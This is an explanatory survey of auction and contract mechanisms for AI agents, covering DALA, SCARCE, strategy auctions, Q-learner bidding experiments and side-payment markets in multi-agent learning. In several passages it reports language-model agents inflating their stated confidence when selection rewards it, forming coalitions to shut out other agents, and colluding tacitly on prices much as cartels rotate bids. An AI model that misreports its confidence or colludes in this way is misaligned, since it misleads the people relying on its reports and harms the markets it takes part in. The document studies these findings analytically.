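*Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested DALA on teams in which each agent has only part of the information needed to answer a question. If every agent broadcasts everything, the team wastes tokens on repetition. DALA makes the agents compete to speak, and several can win the same round, unlike in Economy of Minds.

Each agent first drafts a message. A small neural network marks the words of the question with importance weights, and the language model writes the draft with these weights in view. A second network then predicts v, the reward the team can expect if the agent sends the draft. A formula turns this into a bid:

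bid = max(0, (v − v̄) / (σL))

Here v̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of v across all drafts in the round, and L is the draft's length in tokens. The bid measures value per token, relative to the other drafts. An agent whose draft has below-average value bids 0 and stays silent, so at least one agent is silent in every round, even if all the drafts are useful. For the other agents, preset thresholds determine whether they send their full text, a summary or just keywords.

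### Three messages and 250 tokens

Suppose 1,000 tokens remain for four rounds. DALA divides them evenly, so this round's limit is 250. In a team of five, two drafts are below average and these three are left:

| Message | (v − v̄)/σ | Length | Bid (in thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 200 | 6 |
| B | 0.6 | 120 | 5 |
| C | 0.4 | 100 | 4 |

DALA picks the set with the highest total bid among those that fit the limit. B and C together take 220 tokens, and their bids total 9. A's bid is only 6, and A doesn't fit alongside either of them, so B and C win.

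Under the VCG rule, each winner pays the loss it causes the others. Without B, the best choice would be A, worth 6. With B, the others get only C's 4, so B pays 2. Without C, the best choice would again be A. With C, the others get B's 5, so C pays 1.

A loses even though its predicted value (1.2) is higher than that of B and C combined (1.0). The method counts length twice, once in the bid and again in the limit. If the agents bid plain values, A would win. But in the experiments, bidding plain values lowered accuracy and used more tokens, so the extra penalty on long messages seems to have been useful.

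### Why choosing the winners is hard

Taking the highest bid first would have selected A and left 50 tokens unused. Guaranteeing the best set requires comparing combinations, and their number doubles with every message. Three messages form 8 sets, counting the empty one, and thirty form more than a billion. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

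For a small team, dynamic programming solves this easily. It goes through the messages one at a time and records the best total for every length up to the limit. With five messages and a limit of 250 tokens, it needs about 1,250 entries. The VCG payments then take one more such calculation per winner.

The problem gets worse if the value of a message depends on which others go with it. Two messages that contain the same formula are worth little more than one, while a formula and the number to put into it may be useless without each other. An auction that accounted for this would need a value for every bundle, and ten messages can form 1,023 bundles. DALA avoids this by adding up separate bids. Fan and colleagues rely on training to teach the agents which messages combine well.

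### A payment on top of a shared reward

In training, each agent receives

α × (the team's progress on the task) − β × (its own VCG payment)

where α and β are fixed weights and agents that stay silent pay nothing. The two networks learn through a version of PPO for teams, called MAPPO, and the value network also learns to match the returns that actually follow. The language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, stays the same. Where a benchmark has no training set, Fan and colleagues trained on 2% of its questions and tested on the rest.

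The DALA paper describes truthful bidding as the dominant strategy under this payment rule, but the usual argument assumes that a bidder gains only from its own item. Suppose agent B's message would advance the task by 5 and would displace one that would advance it by 4. In an ordinary VCG auction, B would get 5, pay 4 and gain 1, compared with nothing if it lost. In DALA, B shares in the progress whichever agent speaks. If progress and payments count equally, winning is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to B and losing is worth 4, so B would do better to withhold its message even though it is the more useful one. The agents can't act on this incentive because a formula sets their bids, and in practice the payment works as a charge for sending messages.

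### Accuracy and tokens

DALA had the highest accuracy on all seven benchmarks, beating the best rival by 0.35 to 2.3 percentage points. The table shows two of them, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Method | MMLU accuracy | MMLU tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, plain prompt | 82.1% | 0.15 million | 85.4% | 3.5 million |
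| Debate between agents | 83.7% | 1.5 million | 90.2% | 22 million |
| AgentPrune-R, which cuts links at random | 84.0% | 0.96 million | 95.8% | 7.5 million |
| DALA | 84.3% | 0.38 million | 96.2% | 6.2 million |

The savings are large compared with debate, but on GSM8K they are only 17% compared with AgentPrune-R. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.18 million tokens for MMLU, less than half the figure in the table. The auction's budget counts only winning messages, although every agent must write a draft before bidding.

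Fan and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.3% | 96.2% | 3.2 million |
| Fixed limit per round | 80.7% | 91.3% | 3.7 million |
| No summaries or keywords | 79.8% | 91.0% | 4.5 million |
| Bids not divided by length | 79.2% | 89.8% | 4.9 million |
| No payment in the reward | 77.5% | 88.3% | 6.2 million |
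| A simple rule in place of learned values | 75.8% | 86.4% | 4.1 million |

Learned values contribute most to accuracy, while the payment saves the most tokens. But on MMLU every reduced version did worse than a single agent with a plain prompt. Even using a fixed limit per round lowered the score by 3.6 points, about ten times DALA's lead over AgentPrune-R, so the system looks fragile. No version replaced the VCG payment with a simpler one, such as a flat charge per token, so we can't tell whether the VCG calculation is worth the added complexity.

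The paper also reports that the agents learned "strategic silence". With a budget of 100,000 tokens, they stayed silent 33–40% of the time, depending on the subject, but with a million tokens they did so only 3–6% of the time. Some of this silence is built in, because DALA shortens messages and forces silence when the budget runs low.

### Five coding agents and one machine

In DALA, a formula sets the bids and an algorithm picks the winners. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) left both to the agents. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a different program from its executable file and documentation. They could run and test code only on one machine, which they shared in slots of up to five minutes. Each agent had 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits. Waiting in the queue counted against the deadline, but negotiating didn't. A run had up to four tasks in a row.

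An agent that needs the machine goes through four phases:

1. It states the position it wants in the queue, the length of its slot and its bid.
2. It gives its reasons.
3. It can send private messages, which the other agents may answer or ignore.
4. It votes by ranking all the candidates.

The scheduler sets the order from the votes. Each agent then pays its own bid when its slot begins, even if it got a worse position than it wanted. The agents are prompted to rank mainly by price, but nothing enforces this. A high bid helps only if the other agents take it into account when they vote, and an agent may get a good position with a lower bid by sending a persuasive message or calling in an old favour.

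### Favours, precedents and coalitions

Kumar and colleagues looked for "institutions", rules or commitments that the agents invent themselves and that affect later rounds. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, and another later cited this as the group's established rule. Two agents agreed to alternate for the rest of a task. Another agent gave up a better slot to keep a promise, reasoning that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it means giving something up.

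Language models sorted more than 1,500 records of such negotiations into 21 kinds of behaviour. The table covers four of them and gives the share of first-task rounds in which each appeared.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning or promising favours | 19% | 13% | 18% | 21% |
| Forming a coalition | 14% | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| Protecting a reputation | 30% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
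| Using a coalition to shut others out | 2% | 3% | 0% | 6% |

The other four models, which were older or smaller, showed almost none of these behaviours and mostly used simple rules such as letting the shortest job go first. When GLM-5.3 had no memory of earlier rounds, the first three behaviours disappeared.

When one agent started with 500 extra credits, the result depended on the model. The richer GLM-5.3 agent spent heavily at first and took first place in 45% of its rounds, but in only 11% once it had less than a third of its credits left. The richer GPT-5.6 Luna agent took first place in 73% of its rounds overall. When deadlines were unequal, GLM-5.3 agents that were short of time outbid the others in the first two tasks. By the third they bid much less, apparently because they had concluded that they couldn't finish.

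The models' weights don't change, so the agents learn only through text they carry forward within a run: summaries of past negotiations, notes they save for themselves and a report after each task. The designers instructed the model to keep promises about future rounds almost word for word when condensing old rounds, along with any rule for settling ties. The agents invented their own arrangements, but the designers made sure that these would be remembered. The after-task reports may have had the opposite effect, because they encourage agents to drop any strategy that didn't lead to a finished program. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the bidding wars that replaced many of the friendly arrangements late in a run.

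The effect on finished work is unknown. No agent completed a program in the first task, whichever model it used, and even the best system on the benchmark's public leaderboard fully solves only 4.5% of the programs. Kumar and colleagues say they haven't established whether the institutions help or harm the group, and they didn't compare the negotiations with a central scheduler. They warn that taking turns to win resembles bid rotation, which human cartels practice.

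Cooperation of this kind can also depend on a few lines of the prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), language-model agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. When told in the prompt that everyone would save money if all lowered their bids together, two agents did so and came close to the best joint result.

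### Plans as bids

In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026), four models of different sizes bid for a whole task by each writing a short plan for doing it. A plan's cost is the model's price per token times the plan's length, which is included because longer plans tend to lead to longer and less reliable work. Its value combines scores from all four models, including the one that wrote it, with a statistical measure of how much information the plan contains. The plan with the lowest weighted cost minus value wins. Before the work starts, cheaper models that lost can study winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and bid again.

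The largest model costs $0.36 per million tokens and the smallest $0.05, so a 100-token plan from the largest has the same cost score as a 720-token plan from the smallest. On search tasks, the auction reached 67.3% accuracy at an average price of $0.21 per million tokens, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone. On coding tasks, it reached 61.1% at $0.27, compared with 58.4%. Without the second attempt, accuracy was 66.4% on search and 59.9% on coding, so more than half of each gain came from choosing between the first plans.

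Nobody pays in this auction, and a model gains nothing by winning. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) don't consider it a literal market, since the agents don't price their own chances of success or their costs.

### Talks, a mediator or a formula

*SCARCE* did not compare its approach with other ways of settling the conflict. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways in a small power-grid simulation, though none uses bids or payments. One agent's goal was to save money by running diesel generators and discharging batteries. The other had to save fuel and charge the batteries in case of an outage. The agents either negotiated directly, went through a mediator (another language-model agent) or submitted proposals to a fixed formula.

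The formula takes a weighted average of the two proposals, and after the first round an agent's weight is

(distance of its first proposal from the last average) / (distance of its current proposal from the last average)

This rewards concessions, but it also rewards an exaggerated opening. An agent that started 10 units from the average and is now 5 away has a weight of 2. If it had started 20 units away, its weight would be 4.

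The table gives average scores over 20 trials, where 1 is an agent's best possible result.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation came closest to outcomes that neither agent could improve on without hurting the other, but its results varied most between trials. Poudel and colleagues also call it the least fair, based on how individual trials scattered, although the mediator's results were the most lopsided on average. All 20 trials used the same hour of the same simulated day, so the ranking may not hold for other conflicts.

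### Honest bids from poor judges

A truthful payment rule gives a language model reason to bid what it thinks its message is worth, but that estimate may be wrong. Suppose C's message in the earlier example is worthless, but C estimates its value at 4. C bids 4 and pays its charge of 1, and the team sends B and C, worth 5 in total, instead of A, worth 6.

Fradkin and Krishnan measured such errors. They asked six models to estimate their chances of solving each of 93 programming tasks. The models solved 75–81% of them, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated each model's bids for a truthful auction, in which it gets a job if its asking price is below a price drawn at random between $0 and $1. A failure costs $2, so, ignoring token costs, a model with a chance p of success breaks even at a price of

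2(1 − p)/p

GPT-5.2's estimates of its chance of success averaged 63%, which gives an asking price of $1.16, too high to win an auction. Its actual success rate was 81%, which would have given a price of $0.48. It won only 5% of the auctions, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which was overconfident but had the same success rate, won 85%.

A truthful rule is still useful, because models also exaggerate when they gain from it. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed each agent's answer and evidence, then asked again for its confidence under different rewards. When the agents gained from being selected, their stated confidence rose by 22 percentage points on average. An added reward for accuracy cut the rise to 7 points, but about half the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating still did so. Near the cutoff, a small exaggeration can win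 a place while only slightly reducing the accuracy reward.

The proposed remedy cancels out the benefit of selection, adds a VCG-style charge and a reward for accuracy, and checks a random sample of results. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent then does best by reporting exactly what it believes. When language models had a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report, their reports were within 1.4 percentage points of their beliefs on average.

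The beliefs themselves were inaccurate. The average squared gap between these nearly honest reports and the outcomes (1 for a relevant answer, 0 for an irrelevant one) was 0.40, compared with 0.25 for an agent that always said 50%. When the agents first improved their estimates together, the average squared gap for their beliefs fell from 0.41 to 0.20, but selecting by the new estimates produced worse search results than selecting by the old ones. An auction depends more on the order of the bids than on their accuracy, so the right agents still win if all of them overrate themselves by the same factor.

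DALA's formula compares each draft with the round's average, which removes errors that all agents share but can't correct an agent that overrates only itself. DALA relies on its value networks, which learn from results, to correct that. *Strategy Auctions* uses a jury, and *Agora* (2026) corrects agents' stated confidence before it auctions parts of a task. All three give bidders less control over their own bids, which reduces the need for a truthful payment rule. This is easier when one operator runs the whole team than when the agents belong to different companies, which may not accept another party's estimate of what their work is worth.

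## How learning bidders come to bid too low

The language models in the last section often misjudged what winning was worth, but even bidders that know their valuation exactly can learn to bid far too little. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) let two Q-learners bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to both. The price settled at 0.95 in second-price auctions but averaged only 0.24 in first-price auctions, even though the learners couldn't communicate and kept no record of past rounds.

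### Two learners and nineteen bids

The learners choose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and a random draw settles ties. After each auction, a learner receives only its own payoff as feedback, which is 1 minus the price if it won and 0 if it lost. If the two played just one auction, bidding 0.95 would be the equilibrium under either rule, because a rival could profitably outbid almost any lower bid.

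Each learner keeps one estimate, Q(b), for every bid b. After a round it corrects the estimate for the bid it has just made and leaves the other 18 alone:

Q(b) ← (1 − α) Q(b) + α [r + γ max Q]

This is Q-learning with a single state. The payoff is r, the learning rate α is 0.05 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. All estimates start above what any bid could earn, so each learner tries every bid before settling on one. After that it usually picks the bid with the highest estimate. It bids at random 2.5% of the time at first, and this share shrinks quickly, so it makes only about 125 random bids in a run.

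Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each auction format 1,000 times. The second-price learners ended up bidding 0.95, while the first-price results varied widely around their low average. The two learners in a run always ended with equal bids, because a learner that kept losing would earn nothing and try another bid. To check that the learners hadn't stopped experimenting too early, Banchio and Skrzypacz also ran 100 million rounds with 0.1% of bids made at random throughout. The first-price learners then kept moving among several low bids.

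Theory had not predicted this difference. Analysis of a single auction gives 0.95 under both rules. In the theory of repeated games, patient bidders can hold prices down by threatening to bid high forever if anyone deviates, but the threat works about equally well under both rules. Taking turns to win is easier to sustain in a second-price auction. With very fine bid steps, it requires almost no patience there, compared with a discount factor of at least 0.62 in a first-price auction.

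### Falling back together

A smaller grid, with bids of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose learners A and B both bid 0.2. Each wins half the time and earns 0.4 on average. If A changes its bid while B stays put, A earns the following per round:

| A's bid | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (tie) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

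In the first-price auction, only a bid of 0.4 is an improvement. In the second-price auction, every higher bid is equally good, because A pays B's 0.2 in any case. The first-price auction then tends to go like this:

1. A tries 0.4 a few times, finds that it pays better and switches to it.
2. B now loses every round. Its estimate for 0.2 sinks until another bid has a higher one, and B starts trying other bids.
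3. After some searching, both happen to bid 0.4. Each wins half the time again, but now earns only 0.3.
4. The estimates for 0.4 fall. A's estimate for 0.2 still dates from the time when both bid 0.2, because A hasn't made that bid since. B's estimate for 0.2 fell only far enough to lose first place. Soon 0.2 has the highest estimate for both.
5. If they return to 0.2 at about the same time, each earns 0.4 again, which confirms the old estimate. If only one returns, it loses and the search goes on.

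Old estimates also change slowly. A learner's estimate for tying at a bid of 0.2 forever is 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40, and one loss lowers it only to 39.98.

In the second-price auction, A has no reason to stay one step above B. It may just as well bid 0.8, so their next tie tends to be at a higher bid. Once both are at the top, a learner that tries a lower bid loses, and the other gains nothing by lowering its own bid. In a first-price auction, the other would drop to just above the lower bid because that saves money.

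Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others. The first was that second-price auctions are easier to learn because they have a dominant bid. But when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, which leaves no dominant bid, prices still rose gradually as the second-highest bid got more weight. The second was that learners find a profitable change of bid more easily when more such changes exist. Restricting experiments to neighbouring bids removed that advantage but changed little. The third was that second-price learners never discover low prices. When both learners started at 0.4 and explored more, the second-price pair still raised their bids to the top of the range, while the first-price pair kept theirs low.

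Finally, they added an artificial push towards low bids, and prices fell in second-price auctions too. This shows that such a push is enough to lower prices, but it is weaker evidence that the push in ordinary first-price auctions comes from winners trying to save money.

The same account explains why bids don't fall all the way to 0.05. A searching learner that bids 0.05 almost never wins, so the two learners rarely bid 0.05 at the same time. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added several negative bids, which amounted to staying out of the auction, the learners settled on the lowest positive bids more often. A minimum price of 0.2 removed the lowest outcomes, but bids below it also became ways of staying out, which made it easier for both learners to end up bidding just above the minimum. A third bidder made low prices less common, until the experimenters raised the discount factor to 0.999.

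Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices away from the competitive level without an agreement. The usual explanation relies on threats, which these learners can't make. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) instead attributes such results to statistical errors in a misspecified model. The learners mistakenly treat a changing rival as part of a fixed environment, as the two robots did at the doorway. Banchio and Skrzypacz don't call the learners' model misspecified, however, because each round's payoff depends only on that round's bids.

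### Telling losers what would have won

When Google moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began to tell bidders the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, a learner can work out what every possible bid would have earned, R(b), and correct all its estimates at once:

Q(b) ← (1 − α) Q(b) + α [R(b) + γ max Q], for every b

Suppose A and B have just tied at 0.4 in the small example. A can now calculate that 0.2 would have earned nothing, 0.4 earns 0.3 on average, 0.6 would have earned 0.4 and 0.8 would have earned 0.2. A's outdated estimate for 0.2 falls, and A moves up to 0.6. B has the same kind of data and does the same. Bids can stop rising at 0.6, because a tie there earns 0.2 on average, the same as winning outright at 0.8.

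On the full grid, the climb can stop at 0.90 for the same reason, and in 500 runs with this feedback the first-price learners bid close to the competitive level. But whether this feedback helps depends on how the learner uses it. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that a more sophisticated program could remember its rival's recent bids and learn to take turns, in which case extra feedback might make collusion easier.

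In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues placed two language-model bidders with equal, fixed valuations in a first-price auction much like the one used with Q-learners. After each round, the models learned whether they had won and the lowest bid that would have won. In the paper's main experiments, language models acting as sellers reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high prices went. The paper reports that these findings extend to auctions. If so, the feedback that made Q-learners compete isn't enough to make language models compete. That feedback corrects outdated estimates, but a language model can also consider how its rival will react to a higher bid.

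### Other learners, other prices

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low first-price bids and found that they depended on the learners' settings. Q-learners whose estimates started at 0 reached the equilibrium. Q-learners with the original high starting estimates and constant exploration kept returning to low bids. Learners with a discount factor of 0.25 bid close to the equilibrium even with high starting estimates.

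The outcome also depended on the opponent's algorithm. A Q-learner reached the equilibrium, though slowly, against Exp3, an algorithm that gradually becomes more likely to choose the bids that have earned it the most. Two Exp3 bidders got there quickly. Most other pairings did too, but two copies of UCB1, which favours bids it has tried less often, also settled on low prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that collusion is the exception, particularly since real bidders use a mixture of algorithms. This is less reassuring on a platform that supplies the same bidding agent to thousands of advertisers, because their bidders share an algorithm.

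They also show that low first-price revenue doesn't have to be a failure to reach equilibrium. Advertising agencies often try to maximise return on investment, (v − p)/p, rather than profit, v − p. Suppose there are two such bidders, with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a minimum price of 0.05. In equilibrium each bids

v / (1 − ln 0.05 + ln v)

A bidder with a valuation of 1 therefore bids 0.25, while one that maximises profit would bid 0.50. The 0.25 nearly equals the average in Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment, but here neither bidder can do better by bidding differently. In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is still best for both kinds of bidder. A seller whose revenue falls after switching to first-price auctions can't tell from prices alone whether the bidders have learned badly or are pursuing a different goal.

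Some learners provably avoid the problem when they set prices as sellers. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, define a broad class of learners that almost never choose an action if some other action has done better in nearly every past round. They prove that two competing sellers of this kind end up close to the competitive price. Q-learners that remember the last prices fall outside the class, because they can learn that cutting their price leads to a price war later.

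Neither part of this carries over directly to Banchio and Skrzypacz's auction. Their learners have no memory, so every bid leads to the same next state, and foresight of this kind can't explain their low bids. The proof also works by ruling out actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the rival does, and the first-price auction has no such actions. Against a rival bidding 0.95, all lower bids earn 0, and against a rival bidding 0.05, a bid of 0.95 earns less than most other bids. For that auction, Bichler and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Deng and colleagues that a narrower class of learners, which includes Exp3, reaches the equilibrium if at least two bidders share the highest valuation.

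### Ten settings at once

In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) varied ten features of a Q-learning auction at once across 1,024 simulations of 100,000 rounds each. The features included the payment rule, the number of bidders, the discount factor, the starting estimates and whether learners corrected one estimate or all of them. Every bidder again valued the item at 1. Average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by about 0.17, far more than any other change.

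These averages cover many situations that Banchio and Skrzypacz didn't study. For example, half of the simulations had a minimum price of 0.5, which rules out a price of 0.24. But those without a minimum still averaged about 0.79. Rawat's estimated effects imply that second-price auctions earned only about 0.02 more in the closest match to the original experiment (two patient learners that correct one estimate at a time).

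In Rawat's experiments, correcting all estimates at once lowered the seller's revenue slightly on average, even in first-price auctions, where Banchio and Skrzypacz had found a large increase. The results may differ because Rawat's learners explored more. They began with completely random bids and reduced the randomness over 90,000 rounds, so they tested each bid many more times than Banchio and Skrzypacz's learners did. Rawat measures which settings are associated with low revenue but doesn't try to explain how the learners arrive at it.

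Rawat then replaced the Q-learners with other bidding methods. The table shows average revenue per auction in the first four rows and per 1,000 auctions in the last two.

| Bidding method | First-price | Second-price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed valuations | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% |
| Q-learning, changing valuations | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% |
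| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% |
| Budget pacing, dual method | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% |
| Budget pacing, PI controller | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% |

LinUCB and Thompson sampling use information about the current auction to estimate what each bid will earn. When bidders used these algorithms, second-price auctions raised more revenue than first-price auctions, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's study, but by a much smaller margin.

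A common objection to this research, which Rawat shares, is that the main bidding systems on large advertising platforms don't work like Q-learning. The last two rows therefore cover the pacing agents that these systems use. A pacing agent multiplies all its valuations by one factor, which it keeps adjusting so that the budget lasts. The dual method adjusts the factor after each payment, while the PI controller responds to the total gap between planned and actual spending.

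First-price auctions earned more with pacing agents, probably because these agents scale their bids to their budgets instead of searching for the lowest winning bid, and a first-price winner pays its whole bid. Under the PI controller, most of this advantage came from markets with generous budgets, and the two formats earned similar amounts when budgets were tight.

Pacing agents with little money also bid well below their valuations, which can look like collusion in the data. Rawat warns that the two problems need opposite remedies. Switching to second-price auctions may help against learners that drift to low bids, but it would have cost the seller money here. Budget size had the largest effect on revenue, and changing the auction format can't make up for small budgets.

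### Sharing instead of winning

Learners converge more reliably when a slightly higher bid brings a slightly larger share. In a proportional-share auction, also called the Kelly mechanism, each bidder pays its bid and receives

(own bid) / (sum of all bids + δ)

of a divisible resource, where δ is a small constant. Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, study bidders that value a share x at a ln x, for instance network operators that buy bandwidth and want to divide it fairly among their users. The constant a is then the number of users an operator serves.

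They prove that this auction has exactly one Nash equilibrium and that the bidders reach it if they all use the same learning rule. The proof covers three rules. Under gradient ascent, a bidder moves its bid a little in the direction that would have raised its last payoff. Dual averaging adds up these corrections over all past rounds. Under best response, a bidder chooses the bid that would have been best against the others' last total, s:

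(−s + √(s² + 4as)) / 2

If two bidders with a = 100 both start at 10, and we ignore δ, their next bids are about 27, 40, 46 and 49, approaching the equilibrium of 50, where each gets half. They would also get half each if both bid 5, and would pay a tenth as much. But either could then gain at once by raising its bid a little, and the learners always do so. A first-price auction is harder for learners, because a small increase either changes nothing or wins the whole item.

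In simulations with 2 to 20 bidders of equal size, best response took 6 to 15 rounds to come very close to the equilibrium, and gradient ascent with a fixed step size took 122 to 252. The proof for best response requires a minimum bid of about 12 for two bidders with a = 100, but the simulated bidders converged with a minimum of 1. After each round, all these bidders learned the others' total, much as Google's bidders learn what bid would have won.

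Mixed populations were less stable. When nine out of ten bidders used best response and the tenth used one of the other rules, the tenth bidder's bids kept swinging up and down. Average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium value of about 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.64 to 0.67 across all the mixtures. Ben Mazziane and colleagues do not yet have a theory for bidders that learn by different rules, as bidders in an open market would.

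The auction's design does not prevent bidders from deliberately holding down their bids, either. Yao, Chen and Zhang's language models were also competing for shares of a network, and they lowered their bids together when prompted.

### What low prices cost

A payment rule's equilibrium is a poor predictor of how learners will behave under it. In first-price auctions, learners with a valuation of 1 paid from about 0.24 to 0.95, depending on their starting estimates, the feedback they received and the opponent's algorithm. A designer therefore has to test the rule with the algorithms bidders are likely to use, including cases where many bidders use the same one.

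The designer also has to decide whether low prices are a problem. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, both bidders value the item at 1, so the total value is the same whoever wins. A fall in price from 0.95 to 0.24 moves 0.71 from the seller to the bidders without reducing that total. Even when valuations differ, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auctions, the bidder who values the item most can still win at a low price.

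Revenue and allocation quality can move in opposite directions. Rawat divided the best possible total value, counting each bidder's value only up to its budget, by the total that the pacing agents achieved. Under the dual method, the payment rule affected revenue but had no significant effect on this ratio. Under the PI controller, first-price auctions earned 29% more revenue but allocated slightly worse, with a ratio about 0.03 higher.

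Low prices do more damage in a chain of trades, such as Chang and colleagues' society of modules, because they keep the final reward from reaching the early moves.

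## Contracts and side payments between learning agents

In an auction, agents pay to win an item or a turn, but agents can also pay each other directly for how they behave. Such side payments can help in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if none did.

Suppose two warehouse robots can each clear the other's path. Doing so (cooperating) costs a robot 1 and is worth 2 to the other. A robot that neither gives nor receives help earns 1. The rewards, with A's first, form a Prisoner's Dilemma:

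| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever B does. At the doorway, each robot's best choice kept changing as the other learned, but here it stays the same. Both robots learn to defect, and each earns 1 instead of the 2 it would earn if both cooperated.

Now let A make a binding promise to pay B 1.5 whenever B cooperates. The table shows the new rewards, and what happens if B makes the same promise to A.

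| Outcome | Only A promises | Both promise |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5, 3.5 | 2, 2 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only A makes a promise, B earns 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever A does. A still earns more by defecting, so each robot ends up with 1.5. If both make promises, both do better by cooperating, and each earns 2 because the two payments cancel out. Any promise above 1, the amount a robot gains by defecting, would work.

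### Buying shares and buying actions

Learning agents would have to work out contracts or side payments themselves. In *Stochastic Market Games*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2022) give them "market actions" in addition to their ordinary ones. After each step, the environment enforces every trade through a market function, which checks which offers match and moves reward between the agents. Each agent then learns independently from its adjusted reward.

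In the unconditional or "shareholder" market, an agent can sell another agent a share in its own reward. The holder collects a fixed fraction of that reward, called the dividend, and doesn't have to do anything in return. If the two robots each hold half of the other's reward, both receive the average, as in the "both promise" column above. Any dividend above a third makes cooperating the better choice.

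The conditional or "action" market works more like the promises. An agent names an action it wants another agent to take and pays a preset price if the other agent takes it in the same step.

Schmid and colleagues first tested the action market on two Q-learners in a game with an adjustable level of conflict between the players' interests. With the market, total reward was at or close to the maximum at every level of conflict, while without it the learners fell short when the conflict was strong. They then tested a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where learners without a market usually ended up defecting. With a market, the learners switched to mutual cooperation after about 500 steps, but only when the price was negative. At a price of −1.9, an agent that names an action receives 1.9 if the other takes it, so naming "defect" amounts to fining the other agent for defecting. The fined agent never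 agreed to this, which doesn't fit the paper's argument that voluntary trades make everyone better off. Under the stated rule, an agent could also name "cooperate" and fine a reliable partner for cooperating. The paper doesn't discuss why cooperation survived despite this incentive.

The larger tests had 4, 8 and 16 agents. In Smartfactory, each agent has to visit a set of machines, and a machine is out of use for eight steps after each visit. Finishing a high-priority task earns 5 and a low-priority task earns 1, so the group gains if low-priority agents let the others go first. In Refinery, a refiner can consume raw material for a reward of 0.02 or refine it. Only other agents can consume the refined product, which earns them 5, so a selfish refiner never refines. A dividend of half a percent from the agent that consumes the product would give the refiner 0.025, enough to make refining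 worthwhile.

In every setting, the group earned the most with one of the two markets, and less without a market or with MADDPG, a method that uses information about all the agents during training. Deep Q-learners did well with both markets. PPO learners did worse with the action market, probably because it gave them many more actions to choose from. In Smartfactory, higher prices and dividends moved more of the total to the low-priority agents. High dividends also made the outcome less efficient, while the action market was less sensitive to its price.

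The number of actions is a serious limit. With 16 agents, an agent that has five ordinary actions would have 160 combined actions in the shareholder market and 380 in the action market. The action market figure assumes that an agent can make an offer to only one other agent at a time. If it could make a separate offer to each of the other 15, it would have more than two trillion combined actions.

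Agents can also end an episode in debt, as Schmid and colleagues note, because they pay only out of positive reward. In Smartfactory, where an agent is rewarded only for finishing a task, one that never finishes could get favours without paying for them.

### One agent proposes, the others accept or refuse

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, replace these step-by-step trades with one agreement at the start. One agent proposes a contract, a rule that sets how much reward moves between agents in which circumstances. The others accept or refuse. If all accept, the contract binds everyone; otherwise, they play the original game. The transfers always add up to zero.

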